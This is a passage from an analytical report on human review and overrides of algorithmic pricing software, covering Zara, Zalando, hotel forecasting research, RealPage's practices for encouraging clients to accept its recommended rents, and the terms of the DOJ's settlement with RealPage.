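In the winter 2010 sale, managers of Zara's own stores followed 61% of the recommendations and franchise managers followed 46%. When managers departed from a recommendation, they more often set a lower price than a higher one. Franchise managers went lower in 38.5% of all their decisions and higher in 15.1%. The median recommended markdown was zero, while managers' median markdown was about 20%. Managers were also more likely to depart from a recommendation when stock was selling slowly. *Believing in Analytics* attributes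 this pattern to the old rule, which the software's screen reinforced by copying the layout of the old stock reports.

Franchise managers' adherence rose 9.5 points only after the second of Zara's two changes to the screen. The first change, in summer 2011, added the revenue measure, which compares the sale's revenue with what the initial stock would have earned at full price. The second, in summer 2012, let managers compare that figure with their own figure for the same week a year earlier.

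Together, the two changes showed managers what the goal was and how well they were meeting it, which may be why the changes worked when the revenue forecast had not. Neither change explained why any particular price was right. The researchers considered whether the new screen had merely reminded managers that the software existed, but a reminder should have worked the first time too.

Adherence rose by 15.3 points among the franchise managers who had followed the software least and fell by 4.7 points among those who had followed it most. Some of this may be regression to the mean, since people with an unusually low or high rate in one period tend to be closer to average in the next.

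It is harder to establish whether the extra adherence led to better prices. The strongest evidence predates both screen changes. *Clearance Pricing Optimization for a Fast-Fashion Retailer* (Caro and Gallien, 2011) reports a controlled experiment in Zara's Belgian and Irish stores in 2008, in which the software raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. This shows that the new process beat the old one on average, but not that every later override was a mistake.

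The other evidence is that Zara's revenue measure and adherence were both generally higher in the winter 2013 sale than in the winter 2010 sale. More popular clothes or a better economy could also have raised revenue over those three years. Zara changed the screen in every country at once, so no group kept the old one. The researchers compared franchises with company-owned stores to estimate the effect on adherence, not on revenue, and they call their results on the screen changes preliminary.

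The extra adherence probably helped Zara, because managers' departures tended to be the deep markdowns that the software was built to avoid. But the study doesn't show whether managers gave up only their habitual markdowns or also some overrides that reflected local knowledge. Adherence stayed below 70% on average, and some of the remaining departures may have been correct.

### What "80% sure" means for a price

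A confidence label is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right, so about 80% of prices marked 80% sure should prove right. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) notes that modern neural networks often fail this test because many of their high-confidence predictions are wrong.

No one can check the claim "we are 80% sure that $2,060 is the best rent" for any single apartment, because the landlord never sees how the same apartment would have leased at another rent. Weather forecasts differ because anyone can check their calibration by counting the days it rained.

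The vendor can make a narrower claim, for example that an apartment has an 80% chance of leasing within 14 days at the recommended rent. If that is right, about 40 of 50 such apartments should lease in time. Chance alone could easily produce any number from 34 to 46, but 30 would suggest that the 80% figure is too high. A landlord with ten vacancies a year would need five years to collect 50 cases, so the vendor has to pool data from many buildings, and a percentage that is accurate across all of them may be wrong for a particular building.

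Even an accurate label of this kind doesn't show that the price is good. At $1,700, the software could correctly display a 99% chance of leasing within 14 days, but the landlord would earn $360 a month less than at $2,060.

Overrides complicate the count. If the manager lowers the rents she thinks are too high, the software's original prices for those apartments are never tested, and the prices she accepts will make the software look more reliable than it is. CRA's *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026) points out that overrides also change the demand data the software learns from. This can be useful, because an override shows how an apartment leases at a rent the software wouldn't have tried.

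Past data can partly fill the gap if the company charged different prices in similar circumstances. *Counterfactual Optimal Action Trees (COAT)* (2026) describes readable rules, learned from past data, that an airline used to price optional extras. But if a company raised its prices mainly when demand was already strong, high prices will appear to sell well, and the software will assign them too much confidence.

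Calibration alone also doesn't make a confidence label useful. If software marks every price as 80% sure and is right about 80% of them, it is perfectly calibrated, but its labels don't help the manager decide which prices to check.

### What to show the reviewer

The most useful reasons are facts that the reviewer can compare with what she knows. "Five one-bedroom apartments leased last week, against two expected" is more useful than "Strong market conditions support this rent," which gives her nothing to check. She may know that one employer rented all five apartments for staff who were moving to the city, which would make the week a poor guide to future demand.

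The screen should also list the factors the model leaves out. If the manager can see that the forecast doesn't account for building repairs or nearby construction, she knows where her own information counts. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites Vasconcelos and colleagues for the finding that explanations showing where an AI might fail improve reliance more than general accounts of its reasoning.

*PepsiCo Deploys AI-Driven Pricing and Promotion Optimization at Scale* (2026) describes a tool that lets planners change a price and immediately see the predicted effect on volume, revenue and margin across the company's products. Planners use this to allow for things the model leaves out, such as relations with a retailer. However, the prediction comes from the same model. If a planner cuts a price because a competitor is about to do so, the tool may predict a loss only because its forecast leaves out the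 competitor's cut. It would be better to let planners enter the expected cut and then compare the forecasts.

A range is useful if the screen shows what it covers. Suppose the forecast revenue is within 0.5% of its maximum for any rent from $2,010 to $2,090. If the manager can see this, she knows that a small departure from the recommended rent costs little, so she can round down for a good tenant and save her attention for larger disagreements. A label such as "80% range: $2,010 to $2,090" is less clear, because she might think 80% of similar apartments rent for those amounts.

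Flags on unusual cases can save the most time. In two of Bansal and colleagues' tasks, the AI made seven of its eight mistakes on the half of the reviews where it was less confident. A hotel could benefit similarly even from imperfect flags. If 45 of its 1,500 daily prices are wrong and the software flags 75, including 30 of the wrong ones, a manager who checks the flagged prices finds 30 mistakes, compared with about two from checking 75 prices at random.

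The other 15 mistakes are among the 1,425 prices without a flag. A green tick on those prices would discourage people from checking them, just as visible agreement did in the used-car experiment. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, and telling people what a conflict means for the AI's reliability. A hotel could flag a date only when bookings and competitors' prices point in opposite directions, and show how often such dates have needed a correction.

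### Signs that an explanation is only persuading

A designer can test an explanation by changing the price and leaving the text alone. If "demand is rising and competitors are charging more" sounds equally convincing beside $1,960, $2,060 and $2,160, the explanation doesn't help a manager choose among them.

Explanations that never lead anyone to reject a price are also a bad sign. Some recommendations rest on faulty data, and a good explanation should expose a few of them, for instance by showing that the software lists a one-bedroom apartment as a two-bedroom. The landlord can look back at prices later found to be based on such errors. If managers accept more of these after the software adds explanations, the explanations are making review worse, even if the overall acceptance rate and revenue have risen.

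Reviewers who start spending less time on each price and stop opening the list of comparable apartments may be using the explanation as a substitute for checking. A supervisor can test for this by asking a manager what would have made yesterday's recommendation wrong. A manager who used the explanation to check the price should be able to name something specific, such as a cancelled event. Repeating the reason on the screen suggests that the explanation only reassured them.

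## Vendor incentives, advisors and training

A vendor usually gains when clients follow its software's recommendations. Suppose a landlord collects $5 million a year in rent, and a vendor promises that its software will raise that by 4%, or $200,000. The vendor can take the credit if the landlord follows the recommended prices and revenue rises by 4%, but it can blame the overrides if the landlord rejects most of those prices and revenue rises by 1%. Either way, nobody knows what the landlord would have earned by doing the opposite.

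### Why a vendor wants clients to follow its prices

According to the Department of Justice, RealPage told prospective clients that access to competitors' lease data lets landlords outperform competing properties by 2–7%. A vendor can keep making a claim like this only if enough clients charge close to the recommended rents, or if their overrides do as well. The figure doesn't compare landlords who followed the software closely with those who often overrode it.

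Renewals probably matter too, since a client who rejects most prices may doubt the software is worth renewing, but the evidence for this is weaker. The department calls RealPage's licence fees "steep", but its account of how the company raised acceptance doesn't mention renewals or advisors' pay. However, RealPage's job posting includes "customer adoption" in an advisor's work, and in its training the company asked whether a client who wasn't ready for auto-accept was "ready to use revenue management" at all.

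Another common argument is that overrides spoil the data the software learns from. Miroshnichenko (2026) explains in *Human-in-the-Loop Contextual Bandits for Short-Term Rental Dynamic Pricing* that if a manager changes a price and a guest then books, the algorithm may attribute the booking to its own recommended price. Miroshnichenko's system records both prices and gives overridden nights less weight.

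The same paper argues that human approval can also help the software learn faster, because it makes a property's old prices usable as training data. By the paper's estimate, the software then needs about 30 booked nights to get started instead of 150. The data come from a single two-room property, and the argument depends on people having approved prices the same way before and after the software arrived. The paper also treats a p-value of 0.000 as evidence that the old and new prices match, though such a low value in that test normally means they differ.

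According to CRA's summary of a theoretical study by Maxime Cohen and colleagues, people and an algorithm can do better together than either alone if the people's judgment is not too biased and differs enough for the algorithm to learn from it. Early overrides are valuable mainly for what the algorithm learns from them, and later ones when they correct its errors. A vendor that cared mostly about this learning would therefore welcome some disagreement from new clients, but RealPage advised having auto-accept on from the start.

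RealPage may have had a further motive to discourage overrides, because many of its clients compete with each other. The head of its advisory services said that if enough landlords used the software, they would "likely move in unison versus against each other". If one building overrides its recommendation and charges $1,900, the building next door will find it harder to get $2,060. In at least 683 zip codes, the same RealPage advisor was responsible for properties managed by different landlords, so advice that suited one landlord could cost another money.

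Vendors still have a good reason to offer overrides, even if they hope clients will seldom use them, because the option to reject a price helps sell the software. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, people used the algorithm much more often when they could overrule it.

### From setup to "accept all recommendations"

According to the complaint, RealPage wanted auto-accept turned on at setup, even if a reluctant client's limits were 0%, and wanted advisors to then build enough trust to widen the limits. The training material equated the final stage with "accept all recommendations". Each step, such as a move from 3% to 5%, looks minor, so a landlord who would have refused unlimited auto-accept on the first day could reach it without ever considering it as a single decision.

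RealPage trained advisors to have an "accountability conversation" with clients who resisted wider limits, or to give them a "refresher on short term vs long term goals". Both phrases imply that a narrow limit is the client's failing. But a landlord may have chosen a 3% limit because of a data error the previous spring or a promise to long-standing tenants. An advisor who first asked for the reason might learn something that would improve the recommendations.

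Good results under narrow auto-accept limits are weak evidence for wide ones. If auto-accept has made 200 changes of up to 3% without trouble, the landlord knows that small changes are usually safe, but not whether the software is right when it recommends changing a rent by 10%. Changes that large are more likely to come from faulty data. A careful buyer would also widen the limits as trust grows, but would be prepared to find that 3% was the right limit all along, whereas RealPage's training set the end point in advance.

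### Commissions, measures of success and certification

Landlords who used RealPage's advisory service agreed to use AIRM or YieldStar exclusively when quoting rents to prospective tenants. This helps a landlord quote the same rent to everyone who asks on the same day. It also prevents a leasing agent from offering $1,950 on the spot when the software shows $2,060, so the agent has to take any doubts to the property manager.

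Clients also agreed to change leasing agents' commissions to "motivate sales behavior that is consistent with the objectives of revenue growth". The complaint gives no formula, but replacing a flat fee with a percentage of rent could have this effect. If an agent could sign six leases at $1,900 or five at $2,300, the higher rent would bring the owner $11,500 a month instead of $11,400. With a flat fee of $200 per lease, the agent would earn $1,200 at the lower rent and $1,000 at the higher one. With a commission of 10% of the first month's rent, she would earn $1,140 at the lower rent and $1,150 at the higher one, so she would slightly prefer the higher rent too.

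Leasing agents don't approve rents, but they hear how prospective tenants react to the rents. Agents who earn a fixed sum per lease will complain about any rent that puts people off, including some that are right for the owner. Paying agents a share of the revenue corrects this, but it may make them slower to report that a rent is too high, and a property manager needs that information to know when to override.

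The clients also accepted revenue growth, rather than occupancy, as the official measure of the software's performance. There is a good case for this, because a landlord can fill a building by charging too little. Suppose a building with 100 apartments goes from 96 tenants paying $2,000 a month to 93 paying $2,100. Its monthly revenue rises 1.7%, from $192,000 to $195,300, while occupancy falls by three percentage points. By this measure, the software did well, and a manager who wanted to hold rents down and keep the building full was wrong.

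But a landlord who judges the software by revenue growth also credits it with changes in the market. If rents in the area rose by 5% that year, the landlord might have kept all 96 tenants at $2,100 and collected $201,600, which would make the 1.7% a poor result. The landlord would learn more from a comparison with similar buildings that don't use the software.

A landlord could use its own revenue managers instead of RealPage's advisors to review prices, but RealPage had to certify them first. The certification course lasted several days, sometimes with staff from several landlords in the same session. Candidates watched pricing calls with property managers, led some themselves and took a written exam. A landlord that brings the job in-house to get a second opinion will therefore get it from someone the vendor has trained and tested, although reviewers do need to understand the software.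 A useful exam would include some faulty recommendations, such as one based on a week with missing applications, and fail candidates who accepted them.

RealPage also discussed acceptance with its clients as a group. At a meeting of YieldStar users in May 2021, an employee reported that "Rate Acceptance has grown 11% over the past 6 months", which could be a rise in percentage points or a relative increase. One landlord replied that its own rate had risen "tremendously", and a Willow Bridge representative asked, with a smiley, "Are we deciding as a group to remove hesitation?"

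Another landlord said the model was too slow at about a third of its properties, so it was charging more than the software recommended. Rejecting a price therefore didn't always favour tenants. At a meeting that July, RealPage asked users what they consistently considered "outside of the model" when accepting or changing a price.

### Casino-hotels and hotel chains

Hotel companies also encourage their staff to follow the software, as Marriott did when it warned franchisees about "excessive overrides". In the best-known allegation about adoption, guests claim that Atlantic City casino-hotels accepted 90% of the recommendations from Rainmaker, Cendyn's pricing software. They also allege that room rates rose by $15 to $60 while occupancy fell. Paul, Weiss' *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims Against Casino Hotels* (2026) summarises the case.

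If hotels followed the software's prices 90% of the time, that is more surprising at a casino than at an ordinary hotel. A guest who pays $150 for a room may lose another $200 at the tables, so a casino-hotel has an unusually strong reason to override a price that leaves rooms empty. Hotels that overrode the software so rarely either trusted it a great deal, gave it little attention or, as the guests allege, expected their competitors to follow it too.

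The 90% figure doesn't show that Cendyn's staff pressed anyone to accept a price. Guests who sued six large hotel companies alleged, more vaguely, that the hotels "generally followed" recommendations from IDeaS software, according to Bisnow's *Hilton, Hyatt, Four Seasons Among Chains Named In New Lawsuit*. Both claims are about what hotels did with the prices. The evidence that a vendor's staff push customers to accept prices comes mainly from the RealPage case and, to a lesser extent, the Yardi suits.

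### When overrides lose money

Vendors can reply that they discourage overrides because overrides often make results worse. A year-long experiment at an American car-parts retailer supports them. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (2020), Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha studied software that flagged poorly selling products for removal. The retailer's buyers overrode more than half of the software's suggestions. Across more than 30,000 products, the retailer followed the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

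However, George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) reports that the buyers' overrides raised profitability by more than 23% for parts that were new to the market. New parts have no sales history for the software to analyse, but buyers can ask their suppliers what car dealers are ordering. The overall result was negative because the vast majority of parts were mature or in decline. If new parts had accounted for 10% of profit, allowing overrides only on those would have raised a retailer's total profit by about 2.3%.

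The buyers were deciding what to stock, whereas *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) tested price overrides at Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer where three of the four researchers worked. Zalando's algorithm chooses a discount for each product in each country. Category managers can override it only with a lower price, and they set the same discount in every country.

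The first experiment covered about 33,000 products for 15 days. It included only the half of the managers' overrides that Zalando's software predicted would perform worst, and blocked a random selection of them. Blocking these overrides raised prices by 30%, cut sales by 65% and increased profit by 237%. The percentage increase in profit is so large partly because profit started low, with half of these products losing money on average at the managers' prices.

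The second experiment covered 650,000 products and blocked overrides regardless of their expected quality. For products that managers had tried to discount, prices rose by 14% and revenue fell by 38%, with no significant change in profit. Blocking the half of the overrides that the software rated higher reduced profit, so Zalando would do best to block only the overrides it expects to perform badly.

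A vendor should be careful about copying Zalando's approach, because Zalando checked its predictions against its own profits. A vendor that blocked any override its model rated poorly, without running such a test, would be enforcing the model's predictions without knowing whether they were right.

Researchers have studied overrides of demand forecasts for longer, partly because forecasts are easy to score. If the software predicts 80 bookings, the manager changes this to 90 and the hotel gets 84, the software was off by four and the manager by six. In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) examined more than 60,000 forecasts at four companies and concluded that staff adjusted them too often. They asked readers whether their accuracy would suffer if they made half as many adjustments.

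*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) found that raising a forecast was much less likely to improve it than lowering it, which suggests that forecasters were too optimistic. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) confirmed the pattern in about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically helped for just over half of the products. Downward adjustments usually improved the forecast, especially when they were large. There was little evidence that forecasters made good use of information the software lacked.

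A hotel manager who raises a demand forecast will usually get a higher recommended price. If the optimism that leads managers to raise forecasts also affects their pricing, a vendor should question those who want to charge more than the software recommends at least as closely as those who want to charge less. In the complaint's main example of an advisor intervening, the property manager instead wanted to cut a rent that the model would raise. Price cuts still need scrutiny, since Zalando's managers could only lower prices and many of their overrides lost money.

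Koupriouchina, van der Rest and Schwartz (2023), in *Judgmental Adjustments of Algorithmic Hotel Occupancy Forecasts*, analysed 20 million forecasts from 1,752 hotels. More overrides were associated with better forecasts for group bookings and during special events, but with worse forecasts for individual travellers. This makes sense, because a manager may have spoken to a conference organiser, while software can more easily analyse hundreds of separate bookings. But the hotels weren't assigned to override more or less often, so other differences between them could explain part of the pattern.

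Some overrides have little to do with information. *Hotel revenue-management forecasting* gave 57 experienced revenue managers the same forecasts on different interfaces. Those with a slower computer and no chart adjusted the forecasts about half as much as one of the groups with a fast computer. This supports the advice in *Judgmental adjustments*, part of an OTexts forecasting textbook, to change a forecast only because of important information the model lacks, and to write down the reason.

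Average results can also miss the rare cases where human review matters most. *Believing in Analytics* mentions automatic pricing that listed a textbook at $23 million, and a mistake that priced thousands of products at a penny and cost small sellers up to £100,000. A person who overrides 50 prices and loses a little money on most of them could still be worth having if one override prevents an error like that. Minimum and maximum prices would prevent such errors more cheaply, if someone had thought to set them.

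### Better for whom?

These studies evaluate overrides by the seller's profit or forecast accuracy. At Zalando, blocking the worst overrides increased profit because the company stopped selling some clothes very cheaply. Customers who would have bought them at the managers' prices had to pay more or go without. In the second experiment, customers faced higher prices, but the company's profit did not clearly increase.

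Suppose a manager charges $1,950 instead of the software's recommended $2,060, and the apartment leases ten days sooner. The owner gives up $1,320 over a twelve-month lease and gains about $650 from the extra ten days, so the owner loses about $670 while the tenant saves $1,320. A report based on the owner's revenue would count the override as a mistake and leave out the tenant's savings.

A recommendation can also raise rents without anyone accepting it. The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a nonprofit that promotes competition, gives the example of software that recommends a 20% increase to every landlord in an area. Each landlord might safely raise rents by 10%, knowing that the others had probably received similar advice. For an apartment that rents for $2,000, the software would recommend $2,400 and the landlord would charge $2,200. That is more than 8% below the recommendation,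 so even a measure of acceptance that allows a 5% difference would count all of these rents as rejections.

A regulator whose concern is what renters pay may therefore reasonably give little weight to evidence that overrides reduce a landlord's revenue.

### Choices for vendors and buyers

A vendor shouldn't pay its advisors according to how many recommendations clients accept. Suppose a client receives 1,000 recommendations a month and accepts 450, and the advisor gets a bonus at 500. To earn it, the advisor has to talk managers out of 50 rejections. If 20 of those rejections were correct, the advisor earns the bonus partly by making 20 prices worse. The settlement with the Justice Department now restricts how RealPage can discourage rejections, but a buyer of any product can ask how the vendor pays and evaluates its advisors. Bonuses for revenue growth would remove the direct link to acceptance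 but still reward advisors for pushing rents up. Paying them for finding errors in the client's data and settings would be safer.

Advisors should question acceptances as well as rejections. On a weekly call, an advisor could pick five of each at random and ask what the manager checked. The advisor might discover that a manager has been accepting rent increases for apartments closed for repairs.

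The client's own staff should decide on the settings, preferably including someone the vendor hasn't trained. Before widening the auto-accept limit from 3% to 5%, they can look at the recommendations that fell between those figures over the last three months. If there were 40 and the managers rejected 12 for good reasons, the wider limit would have let 12 bad prices through. An advisor can propose and explain the change but shouldn't be able to make it without the client's approval.

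Vendors could also report how overrides turned out. Leiden University's *Hotel room rates* (2019), on Koupriouchina's doctoral research, recommends that hotels record their reasons for overrides and that vendors measure the effect of overrides by type and reason. A report might show that a hotel's changes for conferences improve its forecasts while its changes for ordinary weekdays make them worse. In the research, late adjustments helped more than early ones, so the report should separate overrides by timing too.

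The choice of measure can decide whether the software or the manager looks more accurate. Koupriouchina compared 17 measures of forecast accuracy and found that they gave contradictory results. Suppose a hotel sells 10 rooms on a Tuesday, when the software had forecast 14 and the manager 11. On Saturday it sells 200, when the software had forecast 202 and the manager 210. The software missed by three rooms on average and the manager by 5.5, but in percentage terms the software's average miss was 20.5% and the manager's was 7.5%. A vendor that chose the measure after seeing the results could make almost any manager look bad, so the client should agree on the measure beforehand.

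If the report shows a consistent bias, the vendor can correct for it without blocking overrides. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets found that a statistical correction improved forecasts that people had already adjusted. For example, if a manager's increases for local events have usually been double what they should have been, the software could suggest half the increase and show her the past results. She would still decide, and the hotel could still use what she knows about the event.

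## Laws and court orders on pressing users to accept prices

Under a settlement with the Department of Justice, RealPage may no longer reward its clients or staff when landlords accept recommended rents, or sell software that makes those rents harder to reject. A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026. MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) reported the approval on 18 May. The terms described here are from the text the department proposed in November 2025.

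Fortune (2025) reported that RealPage would pay no damages and admit no wrongdoing. The company expects the settlement to "bless" its existing and future product changes, according to The Real Deal (2025). That overstates the settlement's effect, because states can still pass stricter laws and pursue their own cases, and renters can still sue. The judge's approval is also weak evidence that the terms will lower rents, because the Tunney Act, which governs federal antitrust settlements, requires a court to decide whether a settlement falls within the "reaches of the public interest", not whether it is the best one available.

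RealPage had 180 days to change its software, starting from an earlier order that put the terms into effect while the court considered them. If the court signed that order soon after the November filing, the deadline fell in late May 2026, within days of the final approval. The ban on rewards applied as soon as the court entered the order.

### Who sets the auto-accept limits

Paragraph V.A.1 of the settlement allows auto-accept only if the software requires a landlord or user to "individually set parameters", including a maximum increase or decrease in rent. The complaint had described default limits of 3% a day and 8% a week, and guidance for RealPage's staff to confirm that auto-accept was on. Under the new term, a landlord's rents should change automatically only after the landlord has chosen the limits.

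The Department of Justice published an explanation alongside the settlement. One passage describes this term as requiring only that auto-accept be "able to be configured individually". RealPage's old design already met that standard, because landlords could change the 3% and the 8%. Another passage matches the settlement's stricter wording, so a vendor would be unwise to rely on the weaker description.

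Even the stricter wording leaves some designs in doubt. If the setup screen already has 3% in the box and the landlord clicks "Confirm", she has approved a limit, but it isn't clear that she has set one. Research on defaults suggests that many landlords would keep whatever number they found there. Leaving the box empty would remove the doubt, as would a rule that RealPage's advisors never type in the number, even when the client agrees to it over the phone.

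The settlement doesn't restrict how wide the limits can be. A landlord could allow increases of 10% a day with no weekly limit, and a $2,000 rent could then reach $3,897 in a week without anyone reviewing it. The landlord could also choose that limit once and never look at it again. The settlement doesn't require the software to ask the landlord to renew the limit, or to record who chose it and why.

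RealPage's advisors can still recommend wider auto-accept limits. The settlement lets them discuss prices and settings with individual clients if they use only public data or that client's own data. So the old tactic of turning on auto-accept at 0% and raising the limit later still seems to be allowed, as long as the client enters each new number and nobody at RealPage is rewarded for the change.

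The settlement's definition of auto-accept, read literally, might not cover partial auto-accept. The settlement defines auto-accept as a feature that puts the recommended price into effect if it falls within the limits, whereas partial auto-accept applies a smaller change than the software recommended. This would matter most if RealPage turned on the partial setting for clients who expected to review any change above their limit.

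The limits on auto-accept also don't have to be equal in both directions, so a landlord could still allow larger automatic increases than cuts. According to the department's summary, the settlement requires any limit on increases and decreases to be symmetrical, but the symmetry terms in the settlement itself apply to how the software calculates a recommendation.

### Equal room for increases and cuts

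Paragraph V.A.2 restricts the governor, a rule that allegedly let recommended rents rise on strong days but replaced cuts with a recent average on weak ones. RealPage can now limit how far a recommendation moves from the previous day's only if the user sets the limit and it is the same percentage in both directions. With a 5% limit and a previous recommendation of $2,000, the next one can be anywhere from $1,900 to $2,100. If the best price on a weak day is $1,940, the software can recommend that instead of going back to $2,000.

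Paragraph V.B deals with the hard floor and soft ceiling. Suppose comparable apartments rent for between $1,800 and $2,300, and a landlord lets recommendations exceed the top of that range by 10%, to $2,530. The software must also let the landlord allow recommendations 10% below the bottom, to $1,620. It could then recommend $1,700 for a building that would do best at that rent because it is beside a noisy construction site.

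The table covers these two rules and two others that the complaint criticised.

| Alleged rule | What the settlement requires | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Hard floor and soft ceiling | An option to go as far below the floor as above the ceiling | A landlord may be able to decline the option and keep the floor |
| Governor | Equal percentage limits in both directions, set by the user | Very wide or very narrow limits |
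| Revenue protection | No reduction of the landlord's leasing target, apart from rounding | An advisor can suggest that the landlord lower its own target |
| Sold-out rule | Prices based only on the property's own information | A higher price for the last few apartments |

These terms help a reviewer by removing rules that changed the recommendation before she saw it. If an owner lowers the leasing target on an advisor's suggestion, at least someone at the landlord's company made the decision and can explain it to the property manager.

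### Rejecting a price without obstruction

Under paragraph V.A.5, RealPage can't offer software that "prohibits, disincentivizes, or impedes in any way" a user's ability to reject a recommendation. This is the broadest of the design terms because "in any way" covers even small obstacles.

Letting managers accept recommendations in bulk but reject them only one at a time, as the complaint describes, would now be hard to defend.

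Written reasons are a harder case because an exception lets landlords keep records in RealPage's software about why they rejected a price. The exception protects records that the landlord wants to keep but doesn't mention records that RealPage demands. RealPage would probably break the rule if it required an explanation from every client, as the complaint alleges it did, but it could offer an optional box for notes.

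RealPage could also offer a setting that lets each landlord require explanations from its own staff. A landlord may have good reasons to want such a record, and the exception seems meant to allow it. But the property manager would face the same work as before, whether RealPage or her employer required the explanation. If RealPage's staff persuaded most clients to switch the setting on, the term would have changed who is responsible for the friction without removing much of it.

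Software that held back a manager's price until an advisor agreed to it would clearly impede the manager. An advisor who lets the price take effect and later phones the manager to dispute it might not break this term, which applies to software and services that generate prices or recommendations. The settlement also doesn't bind the landlord's regional manager, who can still insist on approving every rejection.

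The term protects the right to reject a "price recommendation", which may not cover the rents that the software calculates for individual apartments from an approved floor-plan price. The settlement distinguishes between rental prices and recommendations elsewhere, which supports this narrow reading. But a court might well reject that reading, since it would defeat much of the term's purpose.

### No rewards for acceptance

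Paragraph V.C covers pressure from outside the software's interface. It bars RealPage from requiring clients to accept recommended rents or giving them any incentive to do so. It also bars RealPage from giving its own staff an incentive to "solicit, request, or get" a client to accept.

This rules out a discount for landlords who accept 80% of recommendations and a bonus for an advisor who raises a client's acceptance rate. An advisor who sincerely thinks $2,060 is the right rent can still say so and ask the client to accept it, and can earn a bonus tied to the client's revenue growth.

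Paying advisors to get the settings changed would be a closer case. Suppose RealPage paid advisors $100 for each client who raised its auto-accept limit from 3% to 10%. RealPage could argue that the advisor wasn't asking anyone to accept a particular rent. That defence would be weak, because the software would accept more rents automatically under the higher limit, and paragraph V.C covers a "range of prices" as well as single ones.

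Ordinary management can raise the same problem. RealPage's 2026 job posting for a pricing advisor, for example, refers to "customer adoption." The term could mean that clients use the software's features, which the settlement doesn't prohibit. But if it means that clients accept the prices, an advisor's pay and performance review could depend partly on acceptance, even without a bonus formula. A careful company would define the term or remove it from the job description.

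The settlement also bars RealPage from discussing pricing strategies at user meetings or helping landlords discuss them, and it requires someone trained in antitrust law to monitor each meeting. A monitor would have had good reason to step in at the 2021 meeting where a landlord's representative asked whether the group was deciding "to remove hesitation". RealPage can still use such meetings to explain how auto-accept works.

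### Who checks, and for how long

The settlement lasts seven years from the judge's approval, until May 2033, although the department can end it after four. A court-appointed monitor serves for three years from the date the department approves a work plan, and the department can extend that term by up to 18 months. If the department approved the plan at the end of 2026 and did not extend the term, the monitor would leave at the end of 2029, more than three years before the settlement expires.

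The monitor can inspect the software's code, read internal documents and interview staff, and RealPage can't punish employees who talk to it. The documents and interviews matter because much of the alleged pressure came from training sessions and phone calls, which wouldn't appear in the code. The monitor's annual reports go to the department, which generally can't release them outside legal proceedings, so a landlord choosing software can't count on seeing the results.

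Other checks vary in whether they cover pressure on users to accept prices. The audits required of RealPage's antitrust compliance officer cover the software terms but not the ban on rewards. The company's general counsel must certify each year, under penalty of perjury, that RealPage has complied with both. Pricing advisors must swear that they haven't passed on other landlords' data, but they don't have to swear that they haven't pressed anyone to accept a price, although they are the people most likely to know.

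The court could hold RealPage in contempt for a design that technically avoids the settlement's definition of auto-accept but has the same effect. The settlement requires the court to interpret the terms in light of their purpose, and the court can enforce a reasonably specific term even if it is ambiguous. The department also need only show that a violation is more likely than not.

### Objections from the American Antitrust Institute

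In February 2026, the American Antitrust Institute asked the department to explain how these terms would keep rents down. The institute argued that a recommendation can raise rents even when landlords don't accept it, so making rejection easier solves only part of the problem. It considered the difference between recommended and final prices a better measure of influence than acceptance, and pointed out that the settlement doesn't account for it.

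This objection is strong because a manager can freely reject a recommendation and still set a higher rent than she would have charged without seeing it. No term on overrides could prevent that, since she faced no obstacle to overriding the recommendation.

The institute's second concern is that competing landlords will still get prices from the same set of rules, which could raise rents even without confidential data. The settlement restricts some of the rules that favoured increases. RealPage generally can't use other landlords' private data when it calculates a recommendation, but it can still sell the same model to neighbouring buildings.

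The data terms may also have gaps. A landlord who has obtained a competitor's confidential figures can type them into the software, which can then use them for that landlord's recommendations. The institute believes RealPage could also train its models on such figures, but the settlement appears to prohibit that. The institute also found the definition of a competitor's property ambiguous. On one reading, RealPage could keep pooling data from all its clients. The institute thought the stricter reading was probably right, but wanted the department to settle the matter in advance. It cited Ticketmaster's 2010 settlement, which the department had to ask a court to clarify ten years later.

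The Department of Justice received eight public comments on the proposed settlement and stood by it in its *Response to Public Comments* (2026). Learn Laws' *DOJ Stands Firm on RealPage Antitrust Settlement Amidst Public Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the department still believes the settlement is an effective and appropriate remedy.

The settlement provides a way to test that belief. For five years, the department can return to court for stronger measures if it decides that the settlement hasn't fully remedied the alleged violations. The institute wanted the department to track rents in the affected areas to help it decide, and to choose a monitor with enough expertise to enforce the spirit of the agreement as well as its wording. Tracking rents would be worthwhile, but the results would be hard to interpret. If rents in a city rose 4% after the software changed, the department would still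 have to estimate how much they would have risen without the change.

### What the landlords agreed to

The Department of Justice is also settling with landlords that use pricing software. Its *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for Willow Bridge, filed in July, would bar the company from using another firm's pricing software if that software requires it to accept recommended rents or rewards it financially for accepting them. The judgment would also bar rent floors and limits on rent cuts, unless Willow Bridge or the property's owner set them manually and without using competitors' private data.

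Under these terms, vendors that the department never sued would also be subject to the ban on rewards. If Willow Bridge wanted to use a product from a company other than RealPage, that company would have to certify that the product met either Willow Bridge's conditions or those in the RealPage settlement. Willow Bridge's conditions don't mention friction, so a vendor that made users write a paragraph for every price they rejected could still qualify under them. But the vendor would have to accept stricter limits on data, because those conditions rule out models trained on other owners' private data, while the RealPage settlement partly allows such training.

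Willow Bridge also has its own pricing software, called RaMi. The agreement restricts the data that RaMi can use, but the terms on acceptance apply to RaMi only if Willow Bridge licenses it to others. The company could therefore pay its own property managers a bonus for following RaMi's prices. This exemption makes some sense in antitrust law, because an employer that tells its staff what to charge isn't coordinating with a competitor, but it doesn't improve the quality of the managers' review.

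The agreement also treats a landlord's software settings as competitively sensitive information, which Willow Bridge couldn't disclose to competing landlords or request from them as part of setting rents. That would cover details such as the auto-accept limits Greystar shared with Willow Bridge in 2018. A competitor who knows those limits can estimate how fast Greystar's rents can rise without a person's approval, which may be more useful than knowing today's rent.

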